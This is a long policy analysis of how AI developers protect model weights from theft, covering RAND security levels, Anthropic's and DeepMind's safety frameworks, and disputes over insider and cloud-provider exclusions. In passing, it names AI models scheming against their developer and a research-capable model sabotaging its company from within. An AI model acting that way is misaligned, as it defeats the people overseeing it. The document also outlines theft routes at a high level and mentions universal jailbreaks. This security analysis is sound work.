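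The problem with the graded view is that competition will probably be fiercest just when SL5 becomes necessary, which also strengthens the reason against building it alone. Stein-Perlman would like companies to pursue SL5 as fast as they can anyway. If that requires too great a sacrifice, he wants a company to have much better security than its competitors and be ready to show it, to say openly that security is bad because everyone is rushing, and to try to coordinate with the others. An assessor who agreed with him would judge a company in 2025 by how far it had prepared for SL5 and whether it admitted the shortfall, and wouldn't fail it simply for lacking SL5.

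He also made his judgment about SL3 before the 2026 models that Meserole describes, so a developer can't assume that it covers them.

Anthropic sets a lower bar in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026 and separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft", which sounds closer to SL2 than to SL3. For automated research, it wants developers to make a strong argument that theft won't make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even someone backed by a top-tier state. Anthropic says this would likely mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

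The aim is hard to reconcile with SL4, because a top-tier state can mount a larger operation than SL4 should stop. The reason for the choice may be a proviso that developers would need to defend only against attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. SL4 might well be enough if every leading state had joined such a regime. But if one stayed out, the policy's own rule of planning for the strongest plausible attacker seems to require SL5.

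### Whether anyone can build SL5

RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, but Nevo has since proposed a way to reach it that relies heavily on government. He argues that companies won't do enough by themselves because they bear only a fraction of the harm. For example, if a foreign power plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't.

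Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a national program over the next two or three years. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop tools that rewrite insecure software or prove mathematically that software behaves as intended. Other agencies would share protections against hardware tampering that the government has so far been reluctant to release. Officials would also design background checks for AI staff, which have a precedent in the nuclear industry but might require changes to employment law.

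Nevo says no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need much stronger protection. Full-scale, government-owned data centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He would also have the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials.

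The program aims to have the tools ready so that the country can decide later whether to use them. A company could not buy most of these tools on its own, so its promise to reach SL5 depends partly on decisions it doesn't control.

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, works toward the same option from the industry's side. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard adopts RAND's strongest class of attacker, OC5, unchanged. Besides weights and research, the standard protects the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the model's outputs (which an attacker could use for distillation).

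Thiergart and colleagues list 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains. They deliberately include only what a company must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings, influencing chip designs and vetting staff. They assume that most of the usual controls for high-security organizations will also be in place, so their list does not replace RAND's much longer one.

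The draft also avoids RAND's main obstacle, the need to keep the model connected to customers. Thiergart and colleagues plan for a model that works mostly for its maker, so it can be isolated. Larkfield could keep its automated researcher on the isolated network and sell a weaker model from ordinary servers, though the weaker model would remain as exposed as before.

Working under the draft's rules would be slow. Machines that handle the weights would be in shielded rooms, normally without windows, behind interlocking doors, with at least two fully vetted people present at all times. Programmers couldn't write and run code interactively next to the weights, because the company would have to test and sign every program first. To keep research moving, the rules would let AI models run their experiments in confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network.

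Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and commercial chip security generally isn't designed to stop physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop. Nobody can reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has poisoned, so the draft recommends quarantining incoming data and funding more research.

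Timing may be the biggest problem. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page about the project, predicts that on the default path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5. If OpenAI gets its automated researchers in 2028 and the first SL5 site opens in 2029, the model will spend its first year at a site without SL5 security.

### The case that no file in use is safe

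Some people with security experience think the whole project is hopeless. In the LessWrong exchange, Greenblatt first asked for "fully state proof" security and then dropped the word "fully". He explained that he meant an 80 to 90 percent chance that an attack ranking among China's top three cyber operations of the year would fail to steal the weights within two years. If the same odds held for another two years, the chance of keeping the weights throughout would be only 64 to 81 percent.

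A commenter posting as jbash, who described having left "the formal security world", replied. At first jbash took Greenblatt to mean one of the Chinese state's top three priorities of any kind, and said that nothing would give 80 percent protection against that except not creating the target. Greenblatt then quoted RAND's definition of its strongest class of attack. This was a somewhat less demanding standard than jbash had assumed, but jbash still didn't think it reasonable to expect to protect "a file that's in use" for two years.

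In the exchange, jbash gives two reasons. The first is that RAND's measures wouldn't work, partly because they leave out many standard spying techniques. The comment doesn't name those techniques, so readers can't check this, and RAND's list does include bribery, extortion and planted employees. The second is that no company would adopt the measures anyway. In jbash's experience, organizations that hear what real security requires refuse to do it, then put in something inadequate and call it equivalent. RAND wrote of limiting the external connections of a "completely isolated" network, which seemed to jbash to be the start of such a substitution.

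The prediction about adoption has held up better. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explained the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the AI abilities for which the old policy implied protection against state-backed attackers. He sees no plausible way to have that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that it would have a similar effect. He doesn't think Anthropic should do that alone. Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's verdict on SL5 when it announced the new policy, to show how hard the task is.

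Karnofsky works for a company that benefits from this conclusion, but Stein-Perlman, a frequent critic of AI companies, also advises against building SL5 alone. Karnofsky also questions whether the weights deserve so much attention. He worries that Anthropic's focus on them drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks. He still calls weight security extremely important, but says he emphasized it more before he understood how hard it is to achieve against the strongest attackers.

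Even if they are right about the difficulty, a weaker promise may not be good enough. Perhaps a developer should plan for the theft and try to limit the damage, which jbash would prefer but doubts companies would admit they need to do. Or perhaps the developer shouldn't train the model until somebody can protect it. Karnofsky rejects a unilateral commitment to wait because he thinks other companies would carry on. An assessor can dispute that claim about competitors and still accept everything he says about security.

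## Whether any developer claims protection against states

The best-known finding about developers' security commitments is that no developer claims to protect its models against states. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a claim. If a journalist asked Larkfield, the invented developer, whether a foreign intelligence service could steal its best model, Larkfield might say that its security can already stop one. It might promise such security by the time its models can automate research. It might say that the whole industry should have such security by then, without making any promise about its own. Or it might say that it hopes to get there and has people working on it.

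Hired intruders could test the claim about present security within months. The promise would bind Larkfield only once its models reached the threshold. The recommendation and the hope wouldn't bind it, though readers could learn from either how serious Larkfield thinks the danger is. Any of the four answers could refer to routine state operations, which call for SL4, or to a leading state's top-priority operation, which calls for SL5.

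### What AI Lab Watch scored

Zach Stein-Perlman made a detailed case for the finding in his scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025). He listed actions that companies could take to make AI safer and collected public information on what seven companies were doing. He sorted the actions into seven categories and weighted each by its current importance for safety and by how much the available evidence could reveal.

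His security category asked companies to prepare to protect their weights and code by the time AI massively speeds up research and development, even against top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. In RAND's terms those are OC5 operations, so the target is SL5. A company didn't need to have SL5 in 2025 to score well, but it did need to be getting ready. These were the scores on July 13, 2025:

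| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Best of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Preventing AI from scheming against its developer | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
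| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 1% |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% |

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 and said he might return to it or hand it to someone else. He had revised several other scores by then, but his last security scores were the same as in July: 3 percent for Anthropic, 5 percent for Google DeepMind, and 0 percent for OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

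Stein-Perlman also warned that he endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers, because the scores and weights were largely judgment calls. The two-point gap between DeepMind and Anthropic therefore can't support a ranking. The gap also doesn't match the companies' stated aims, since he considered Anthropic the only one that said it wanted protection against states. A score of zero means he gave a company no credit for preparing for SL5, though the company might still be able to keep out most criminals.

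On the AI Lab Watch blog, he writes that a company can't switch to SL5 as soon as it needs to, which is a reason to grade preparation so early. Compressing the work into less than a couple of years would probably cost too much. He expects AI to speed up some of that work before SL5 becomes necessary, so companies might start with the parts that AI won't speed up much. He says these are impressions from talking to security people and doesn't claim to know the details.

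More specifically, he thinks in the blog post that SL5 becomes necessary when AI helps a company as much as making its employees ten times faster would. He estimates that this would only triple the overall pace of AI progress, because computing power matters more to progress than labor does.

He concludes in the post that companies' published plans for powerful AI reach only SL3 or SL4. SL4 covers routine state operations, so this is a weaker claim than saying that no developer plans for states at all. He also added a footnote naming Anthropic as an exception.

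### What four companies said in August 2025

By August 2025, four companies had said that some of their models might be useful to bioweapon makers: Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 and 4.1), OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5), Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think), and xAI (Grok 4). Until that summer, the companies had argued that their models were safe because they lacked such abilities. Now they had to argue that their safeguards, including security against theft, would work.

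Stein-Perlman examined these arguments in a post that August, with a scorecard on AISafetyClaims.org, a second site he had started to check companies' reports on dangerous-capability tests. He cautioned that parts of the site did not yet cover GPT-5 or the latest news about xAI. He judged the companies' current security mainly by whether it could stop criminals, which he thought was the right standard for those models, and assessed their plans to defend against states separately. None of the four companies claimed that it could already stop a state that specifically targeted it.

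Anthropic came closest to meeting Stein-Perlman's standard. It said it was highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal its weights, including organized cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams. Stein-Perlman thought that would be adequate if true. His main doubt was about certain insiders, whom Anthropic had excluded shortly before it had to meet the standard.

Anthropic's promise also excluded some state attackers. The policy, as quoted in the AI Lab Watch post, did not cover state-sponsored programs that "specifically target us", or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Neither exclusion applies to a government hacking group that tries the same familiar attack on thousands of companies, so Anthropic does seem to have claimed protection against the least demanding state operations.

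Anthropic planned a stricter standard for more powerful models, ASL-4, which "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". The company planned to have it in place by the time AI could dramatically speed up AI development, which Stein-Perlman put at roughly two and a half times the normal rate of progress in algorithms. This promise contradicts any version of the finding that covers promises. Stein-Perlman likened ASL-4 to SL5, although a company could describe SL4 in the same words.

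Stein-Perlman didn't find the promise credible. Anthropic had published no plan for keeping it, so he thought the promise amounted to little more than a request for trust. He also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had forecast that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. If Amodei was right, Anthropic would soon need the new standard, and Stein-Perlman saw no sign that the company was on track to meet it. He expected companies to abandon expensive security plans, and in February 2026 Anthropic stopped treating the new standard as a commitment of its own.

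Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, as its framework recommended for such models. It gave no evidence, but Stein-Perlman found the statement entirely believable. SL2 is a modest level for a company with Google's resources, and he thought it too low for a model that criminals might steal and publish. The highest level DeepMind planned for later models was SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

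OpenAI said that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It seemed to believe that it met its own standard for models with "High" capability, but it didn't say so outright, and neither the company nor its written standard named the attackers it thought it could stop. Stein-Perlman found the standard's themes reasonable but too vague for an outsider to easily tell whether a company was meeting it. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. This guess deserves less weight than his assessment of DeepMind, where he had a stated level to judge, because he was inferring the strength of OpenAI's actual defenses from a few general paragraphs.

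xAI made the boldest claim that Stein-Perlman rejected. It said that its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. He called this very implausible, since few technology companies are that secure and even Google doesn't claim to be. He added that xAI had shown nothing to suggest better security than its competitors. On the same day, news broke that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. That mistake suggests carelessness with customers' data, but it is only indirect evidence about the weights, which a company would normally store and guard separately. In any case xAI's words left states out, and Stein-Perlman found nothing in its plans about stronger security later.

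### Frameworks that mention states

Several passages in safety frameworks mention states, but most are about what a state might do with a model, not about keeping a state from stealing one. Meta, for instance, says that it considered both state and non-state actors when it worked out how people might use its models to cause a catastrophe. This doesn't promise protection against theft, because a state can misuse a model through an ordinary account without stealing the weights.

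In March 2025, Anthropic added a similar passage to its policy, a capability threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold describes how dangerous a model is, so a reader would have to look up the security measures attached to it to learn whether Anthropic meant to stop those same states from stealing the model.

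G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, is a better counterexample to the claim that "no developer" promises protection against states. It developed its framework with SaferAI and METR, two of the organizations that study these documents, and it names state-sponsored attackers among those its security should keep out. Stein-Perlman's scorecard didn't include G42, so his remark that only Anthropic wanted protection against states may have been right about the companies he followed.

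It is hard to say how much G42 has promised, because "state-sponsored" could describe a few contractors paid by a small government to send phishing emails, an OC5 operation, or anything in between. The promise might therefore require any level from SL2 to SL5. G42 also doesn't make any of the strongest models, so the most capable states have less reason to test its security than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

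### Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL4

Google DeepMind avoids much of this vagueness by using RAND's numbered security levels. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (April 2026), recommends a minimum security level for each capability threshold and gives reasons for it.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | A theft could be very damaging, but the people whom the model would help most probably couldn't carry out a theft at the level of OC3 |
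| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model, but automated defenses and adaptation by society mean that stronger security is probably not worth its cost |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behavior enough to cause severe harm | SL2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, but much of the speedup would come from the systems built around the model |
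| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more powerful capabilities, perhaps with no effective defense against them |

DeepMind added SL2+ to the scale. It supplements SL2 with measures such as background checks and a team that monitors insider risk, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The measures may also include practice attacks that imitate "advanced persistent threat" groups, skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time and often work for governments. DeepMind might therefore test itself against methods that states use, even though it defines SL2+ by non-state attackers.

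DeepMind's reasoning about cyberattacks shows that at least one developer left out states deliberately. DeepMind accepts that a well-resourced state might want such a model, but concludes that the security needed to stop one would slow innovation too much. A critic would have to challenge its judgment about that tradeoff, or doubt that society's defenses would adapt in time. Its reasoning about weapons is easier to challenge, because DeepMind assumes that whoever steals the model would also build the weapon, whereas Stein-Perlman worries about a skilled thief who sells or publishes the weights.

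DeepMind's top recommendation, SL4, does cover states. DeepMind explains in a footnote that it adopts the goals and principles of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures RAND listed. Its recommendation therefore means that a developer with a fully automated researcher should be able to stop most routine state operations, but DeepMind doesn't recommend SL5. Because DeepMind remains free to choose the measures, a missing item on RAND's list wouldn't show that it had missed SL4. An outsider would need evidence that a routine state operation would probably succeed.

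But DeepMind doesn't promise to have SL4. It describes each level as the minimum that the field should apply, and for SL4 it stresses that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take it on. It could also let development continue with less security than it recommends if it judged that security adequate on other grounds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes SL2+ and describes the company as committing to a higher standard, although DeepMind itself uses the word "recommend". The commentary also criticizes the framework for relying heavily on DeepMind's internal judgment without making clear when outside experts would take part or what they would see. Outsiders might therefore not learn that DeepMind had accepted less security than it recommends.

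The recommendation would also take effect later than Stein-Perlman wants. If AI tripled the pace of progress without fully automating any team's work, DeepMind would recommend SL3, while he would already want SL5. DeepMind justifies SL3 partly by saying that the weights alone would give a thief only part of the benefit. This is reasonable if the thief takes only the weights, but an intruder who reached them might also take the surrounding software, which is presumably one reason Stein-Perlman's category covers code as well as weights.

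Google DeepMind says it may decide on specific measures when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time. It also sets earlier "alert thresholds" to give warning that a model is getting close. But if strong security takes years to build, a few months' warning would help with software and staffing and do little for buildings or chips.

### What remains of Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's policy has changed the most since Stein-Perlman's review. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic still recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for automated research and for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

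Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor in building a model that can automate research, it promises to require a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development as needed. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that kind of argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay development until it can. It also promises a significant effort, though not necessarily a delay, to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. These promises could require SL4, but Anthropic would decide whether the conditions were met.

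Anthropic's own plans commit it to funding and completing "moonshot" research projects that explore ways to reach unprecedented security against "the world's best-resourced attackers". That phrase describes OC5 better than OC4, so Anthropic is looking into stronger defenses than the ones it recommends to the industry, but it hasn't promised to use them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, explains that the company is pursuing the projects because such attackers may target it at some point.

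The archive also shows that Anthropic began two projects in April 2026. One was a small-scale trial of how its staff and systems would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. The other was a method for checking that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help detect tampering but wouldn't stop theft. In May, Anthropic moved the first deadline for the security trial from mid-May to the end of September because it wanted the same people to work on more ordinary improvements first. It also said early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

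In October Anthropic (2026) reported on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its current goals, that it had broadly achieved the substance of both projects. It had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and listed the controls it would need. It had begun putting some of those controls into production and planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. It had not concentrated on the physical protections. This is more preparation for SL5 than Stein-Perlman could credit in 2025, but Anthropic graded its own work, and RAND's scale rates systems by the attackers they stop, so a prototype does not count toward a rating.

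The main security goal on Anthropic's current roadmap is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027. In its summary of the goal, Anthropic refers to "major hardening" but doesn't name a class of attacker. The company also says on the roadmap page that its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before the target date. Anthropic hopes to meet its goals on time or early, but it could have the model for which it recommends SL4 before it finishes these ordinary improvements.

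Anthropic hopes to remain highly protected against most attackers, but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future ones because attackers keep adapting. This falls well short of a claim to be secure against states.

### How far the finding holds in late 2026

The finding is now more accurate for Anthropic and DeepMind than when Stein-Perlman wrote about it. Neither company says it can stop a state's targeted operation today, and neither promises without conditions that it ever will. Anthropic did make that promise until February 2026. The finding is wrong if it means that the two companies ignore states. Both think a developer with a fully automated researcher should have SL4, and Anthropic is studying defenses against the strongest attackers. Neither recommends that the industry reach SL5, the level meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operation.

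The evidence about OpenAI is older. In December 2025 METR still listed the second version of OpenAI's framework, which Stein-Perlman had criticized for not naming attackers. In that version, OpenAI said it would later define a stricter standard for models with "Critical" capability, which might well cover states. According to the triggers quoted in the AI Lab Watch post, a model would have to find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help to reach the cybersecurity threshold. In AI research, it would have to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that for several months. Stein-Perlman thought both thresholds were very high. The hacking abilities that Meserole described to Congress in June 2026 suggest that models have come much closer to the cybersecurity threshold, which makes the missing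 standard more urgent. xAI is harder still to place, because the only statement about attackers that Stein-Perlman found from it was its claim about non-state ones.

A company's silence about states is also weaker evidence about its defenses than it may seem. Stein-Perlman points out that companies' security is so opaque that a company couldn't easily show how secure it is even if it wanted to. In California, a large developer that overstates its compliance with its own framework now risks a penalty, and publicly claiming to stop foreign spies might attract them. Stein-Perlman allows that strong security could help a company win work from the US government, but the company could make that case to officials in private. A developer with excellent defenses might therefore say no more in public than one with poor defenses. RAND's judgment that SL5 was out of reach in 2024, together with Anthropic's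 doubts about isolated networks in 2026, is better evidence than silence that nobody has such defenses yet.

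## Insiders and partner companies left out of the promise

In 2025, Anthropic's security promise did not cover attacks by hostile states or by some of the company's own staff. It may also have left out some people at the cloud companies that run its models. Such exclusions can weaken the rest of a promise, because attackers it covers may get in through the people it leaves out.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, promises to protect its model weights from criminal gangs but not from employees who can access them. A gang tricks one of those employees into giving up her login, signs in as her and starts copying the weights. To keep its promise, Larkfield now needs defenses that work against someone with the employee's access, but it has told its security team not to plan for such a person.

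### The attackers ASL-3 covered

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) combined a standard for preventing misuse of its products with a security standard for preventing theft. To meet the security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, divided attackers into those the company had to plan for and those it didn't.

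| Kind of attacker | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| States | Programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Insiders | Those without access to "systems that process model weights" | Those who have such access or can request it; those compromised by a state |

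The main text of the policy includes "internal employees" among the covered attackers, but a footnote divides insiders into "basic" and "sophisticated" and excludes the sophisticated ones. Anthropic bases these labels on access, not skill, so a skilled hacker in sales counts as basic, while a careless researcher who can request an hour on the right machines counts as sophisticated.

Anthropic left the strongest states and the ten or so groups out of its promise because it expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. That reason doesn't apply to employees, who may know nothing about weapons, so Anthropic needed a different reason to leave them out.

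Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on how the company met the standard, states the exclusions more broadly. Except for undifferentiated attacks by state-sponsored groups, it excludes all "nation-state attackers" and any actor at the level of an advanced persistent threat. More than ten groups could fit that description. Anthropic therefore gave two different accounts in the same month of which attackers it had promised to stop.

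### What changed eight days before the launch

Until May 14, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a well-trained agent of a foreign intelligence service. The promise still covered an engineer with access to the weights who wanted to sell them. The new footnote excluded that engineer and anyone a state had recruited, even clumsily.

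On May 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called the protections a precaution because it hadn't determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them. But it hadn't ruled that out either, and its policy required it to meet the ASL-3 standard in that case too.

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who argued for SL5 in the LessWrong exchange, objected the next day. He first pointed out that outsiders could know little about the exclusion, because Anthropic hadn't said how many employees had the relevant access or could request it, or explained what "systems that process model weights" were. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff. This is plausible, since Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds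 of people had access to the weights even at the most careful companies, although Anthropic may have reduced its number since.

Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could keep the rest of the promise if the group was large. Hackers commonly take over an insider's account and use its access, so he didn't see how Anthropic could be highly protected against organized cybercrime if it wasn't protected against many of its own engineers. RAND's scale supports his reasoning, since it puts insiders and crime syndicates in one class partly because the defenses against them overlap.

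The overlap isn't complete, however. Under the ASL-3 measures, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the access soon expires. These steps are a bigger obstacle to a thief abroad with a stolen password, who doesn't have the key and would have to fool a colleague, than to a disloyal engineer, who has the key and can easily think of a reason. The second approval might still stop the engineer, as might the limits Anthropic had begun to place on how fast data can leave its secure systems. So Anthropic did build some defenses against the people it had excluded, but it hadn't promised that these would be good enough to stop them.

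Greenblatt thought the exclusion would also make it harder for employees to hold the company to its promise. A security-minded engineer can test the defenses by asking how she would steal the weights herself. If she found an easy way to do it, that would have suggested under the old wording that Anthropic was breaking its promise, but it might not under the new wording.

The timing also made Greenblatt wonder whether Anthropic had been out of compliance for a while before May 14, since it's unclear why the company needed to change the old standard if its defenses already met it. He could think of innocent explanations. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, which its policy allowed, or deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage. A late security review may also have turned up a problem. Or Anthropic may have decided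 only after the change that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but that would have left it about a week before the launch, which he thought would be bad in itself.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check any of this, and Greenblatt didn't claim to know that the company had broken its policy. He considered the immediate stakes fairly low and most other companies' policies worse. He objected that the public had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust.

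### Anthropic's reasons

On its policy updates page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" to a footnote. In the policy's changelog, it gave one reason for each of the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 security.

The first was the weapons threshold, for models that could help people with only basic technical training. Anthropic was worried about many people using such a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of writing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that relatively few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk.

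This argument doesn't account for the possibility that a single employee could publish the weights, which would give many people the unguarded model at once. Greenblatt made the related point that someone might steal the model for its commercial value and it might spread from there. Still, he had some sympathy for the view that security mattered less at this threshold.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* later reported that the filters that block help with biological weapons didn't run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges on them. They used the model on Anthropic's terms and didn't have the weights, so this fits the company's view that theft isn't the most likely route to an unguarded model. But it also means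 that the small number of employees with access was a poor guide to how many people could use the model without those filters.

The second threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company said the main danger at that point was that the model would sabotage Anthropic from within, which wouldn't require anyone to steal it.

Greenblatt disagreed with this more firmly. He guessed that such a model might speed up AI research by half, and a hostile or less careful developer that stole it would gain the same speedup. ASL-3 security also had to be enough for every later model until one reached the next threshold, which for AI research meant fitting two years of progress into one. Models could therefore become much more valuable to a thief while the promise still didn't cover an engineer who wanted to sell them.

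### Thieves at the cloud companies

Customers can use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the model in their own data centers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this arrangement broke Anthropic's security promise. He made the argument in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He had sent Anthropic a similar analysis a month or two before, and Stein-Perlman had already raised the issue in public.

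Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host its models. Habryka inferred from the number of cloud regions offering Claude that copies of its weights sit in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at a hosting company ordered the theft, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine with the weights on it, perhaps by altering the access logs or diverting a new copy of the model to a different machine. A competent team could then extract the weights while the machine was running. Anthropic had published a paper on how to make this much harder, but most of the protections in it weren't yet standard practice.

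The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria even in a partner's environment, so Anthropic couldn't argue that its policy excluded partners' clouds. According to Anthropic, partners had to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, audit logs, protections against insiders, and approval before anyone could access a deployed model. These controls should work fairly well against one dishonest technician but seem much weaker against an order from a top executive, since the people who review and approve access work for that executive.

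Habryka considered whether the cloud companies might be among the ten or so powerful groups that Anthropic had excluded. He thought not, because the theft wouldn't require unknown software flaws. And if Amazon and Google counted, so would many other organizations with similar skills, bringing the total well above ten.

Several people found the scenario far-fetched. One critic on X replied that the theft would be a felony and that Microsoft had far more to lose from getting caught than it could gain. Habryka agreed that it was unlikely. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But he noted that Volkswagen executives took a huge legal risk for a smaller gain in the company's emissions fraud. He also argued that Anthropic had promised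 to stop a class of attacker, with no exception for attackers who seemed unlikely to try. He seems right about the wording, since a promise that covers only attacks the company considers likely would be much weaker than the one Anthropic wrote.

Others disputed how easy the theft would be. One commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software that separate customers' data from Amazon's staff. It has no mechanism for even the most privileged employee to read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of success. NCC Group's finding is good evidence that an Amazon employee can't get the weights by logging in. It is weaker evidence about a team that can take the machine apart, and it doesn't apply to Google or Microsoft.

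### The argument over who is an insider

Two people from Anthropic replied to the post. One of them, deputy chief information security officer Jason Clinton, wrote that ASL-3 protections extended to every environment where Anthropic deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud companies, but that he couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka asked whether this held even if a cloud company's executives backed the theft. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied in a brief email that the May 14 change dealt with the concern.

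Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, said the threat was out of scope because of that change. The two replies can both be true, but only if "insider" includes people at other companies. Anthropic could then apply the standard in every data center and still not plan for certain people who work there.

Karnofsky thought the word "insiders" naturally included people at partner companies. He cited the US government's cybersecurity agency, whose definition seemed to support him, and argued that it is hard to defend against anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and they all took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. Claude and Gemini gave the same interpretation. Habryka chose the people and wrote the questions, so this isn't a neutral survey, but the policy's list does use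 the phrase "internal employees". Other commenters searched RAND's 2024 report and found that it gives employees as an example of insiders and rarely mentions anyone else.

Habryka tried to estimate how much the definition mattered. He and the people he consulted had read the policy as excluding around 50 to 100 people. On what he took to be Karnofsky's reading, it excluded 2,000 to 3,000, because the exclusion would cover everyone at the cloud companies who could reach a machine running Claude, physically or over a network. Both figures are guesses. If each excluded person had a one in a thousand chance of stealing the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 5 to 10 percent for the smaller group and 86 to 95 percent for the larger one. Most cloud technicians would find theft harder than an Anthropic engineer would, so the real difference would probably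 be smaller.

Karnofsky rejected the larger estimate. He thought that more of the excluded people were inside Anthropic than outside it, and that the cloud companies didn't have thousands of people with authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that authorization was irrelevant because the footnote referred to access to *systems that process* the weights, which a data center manager has even without permission to access the weights themselves.

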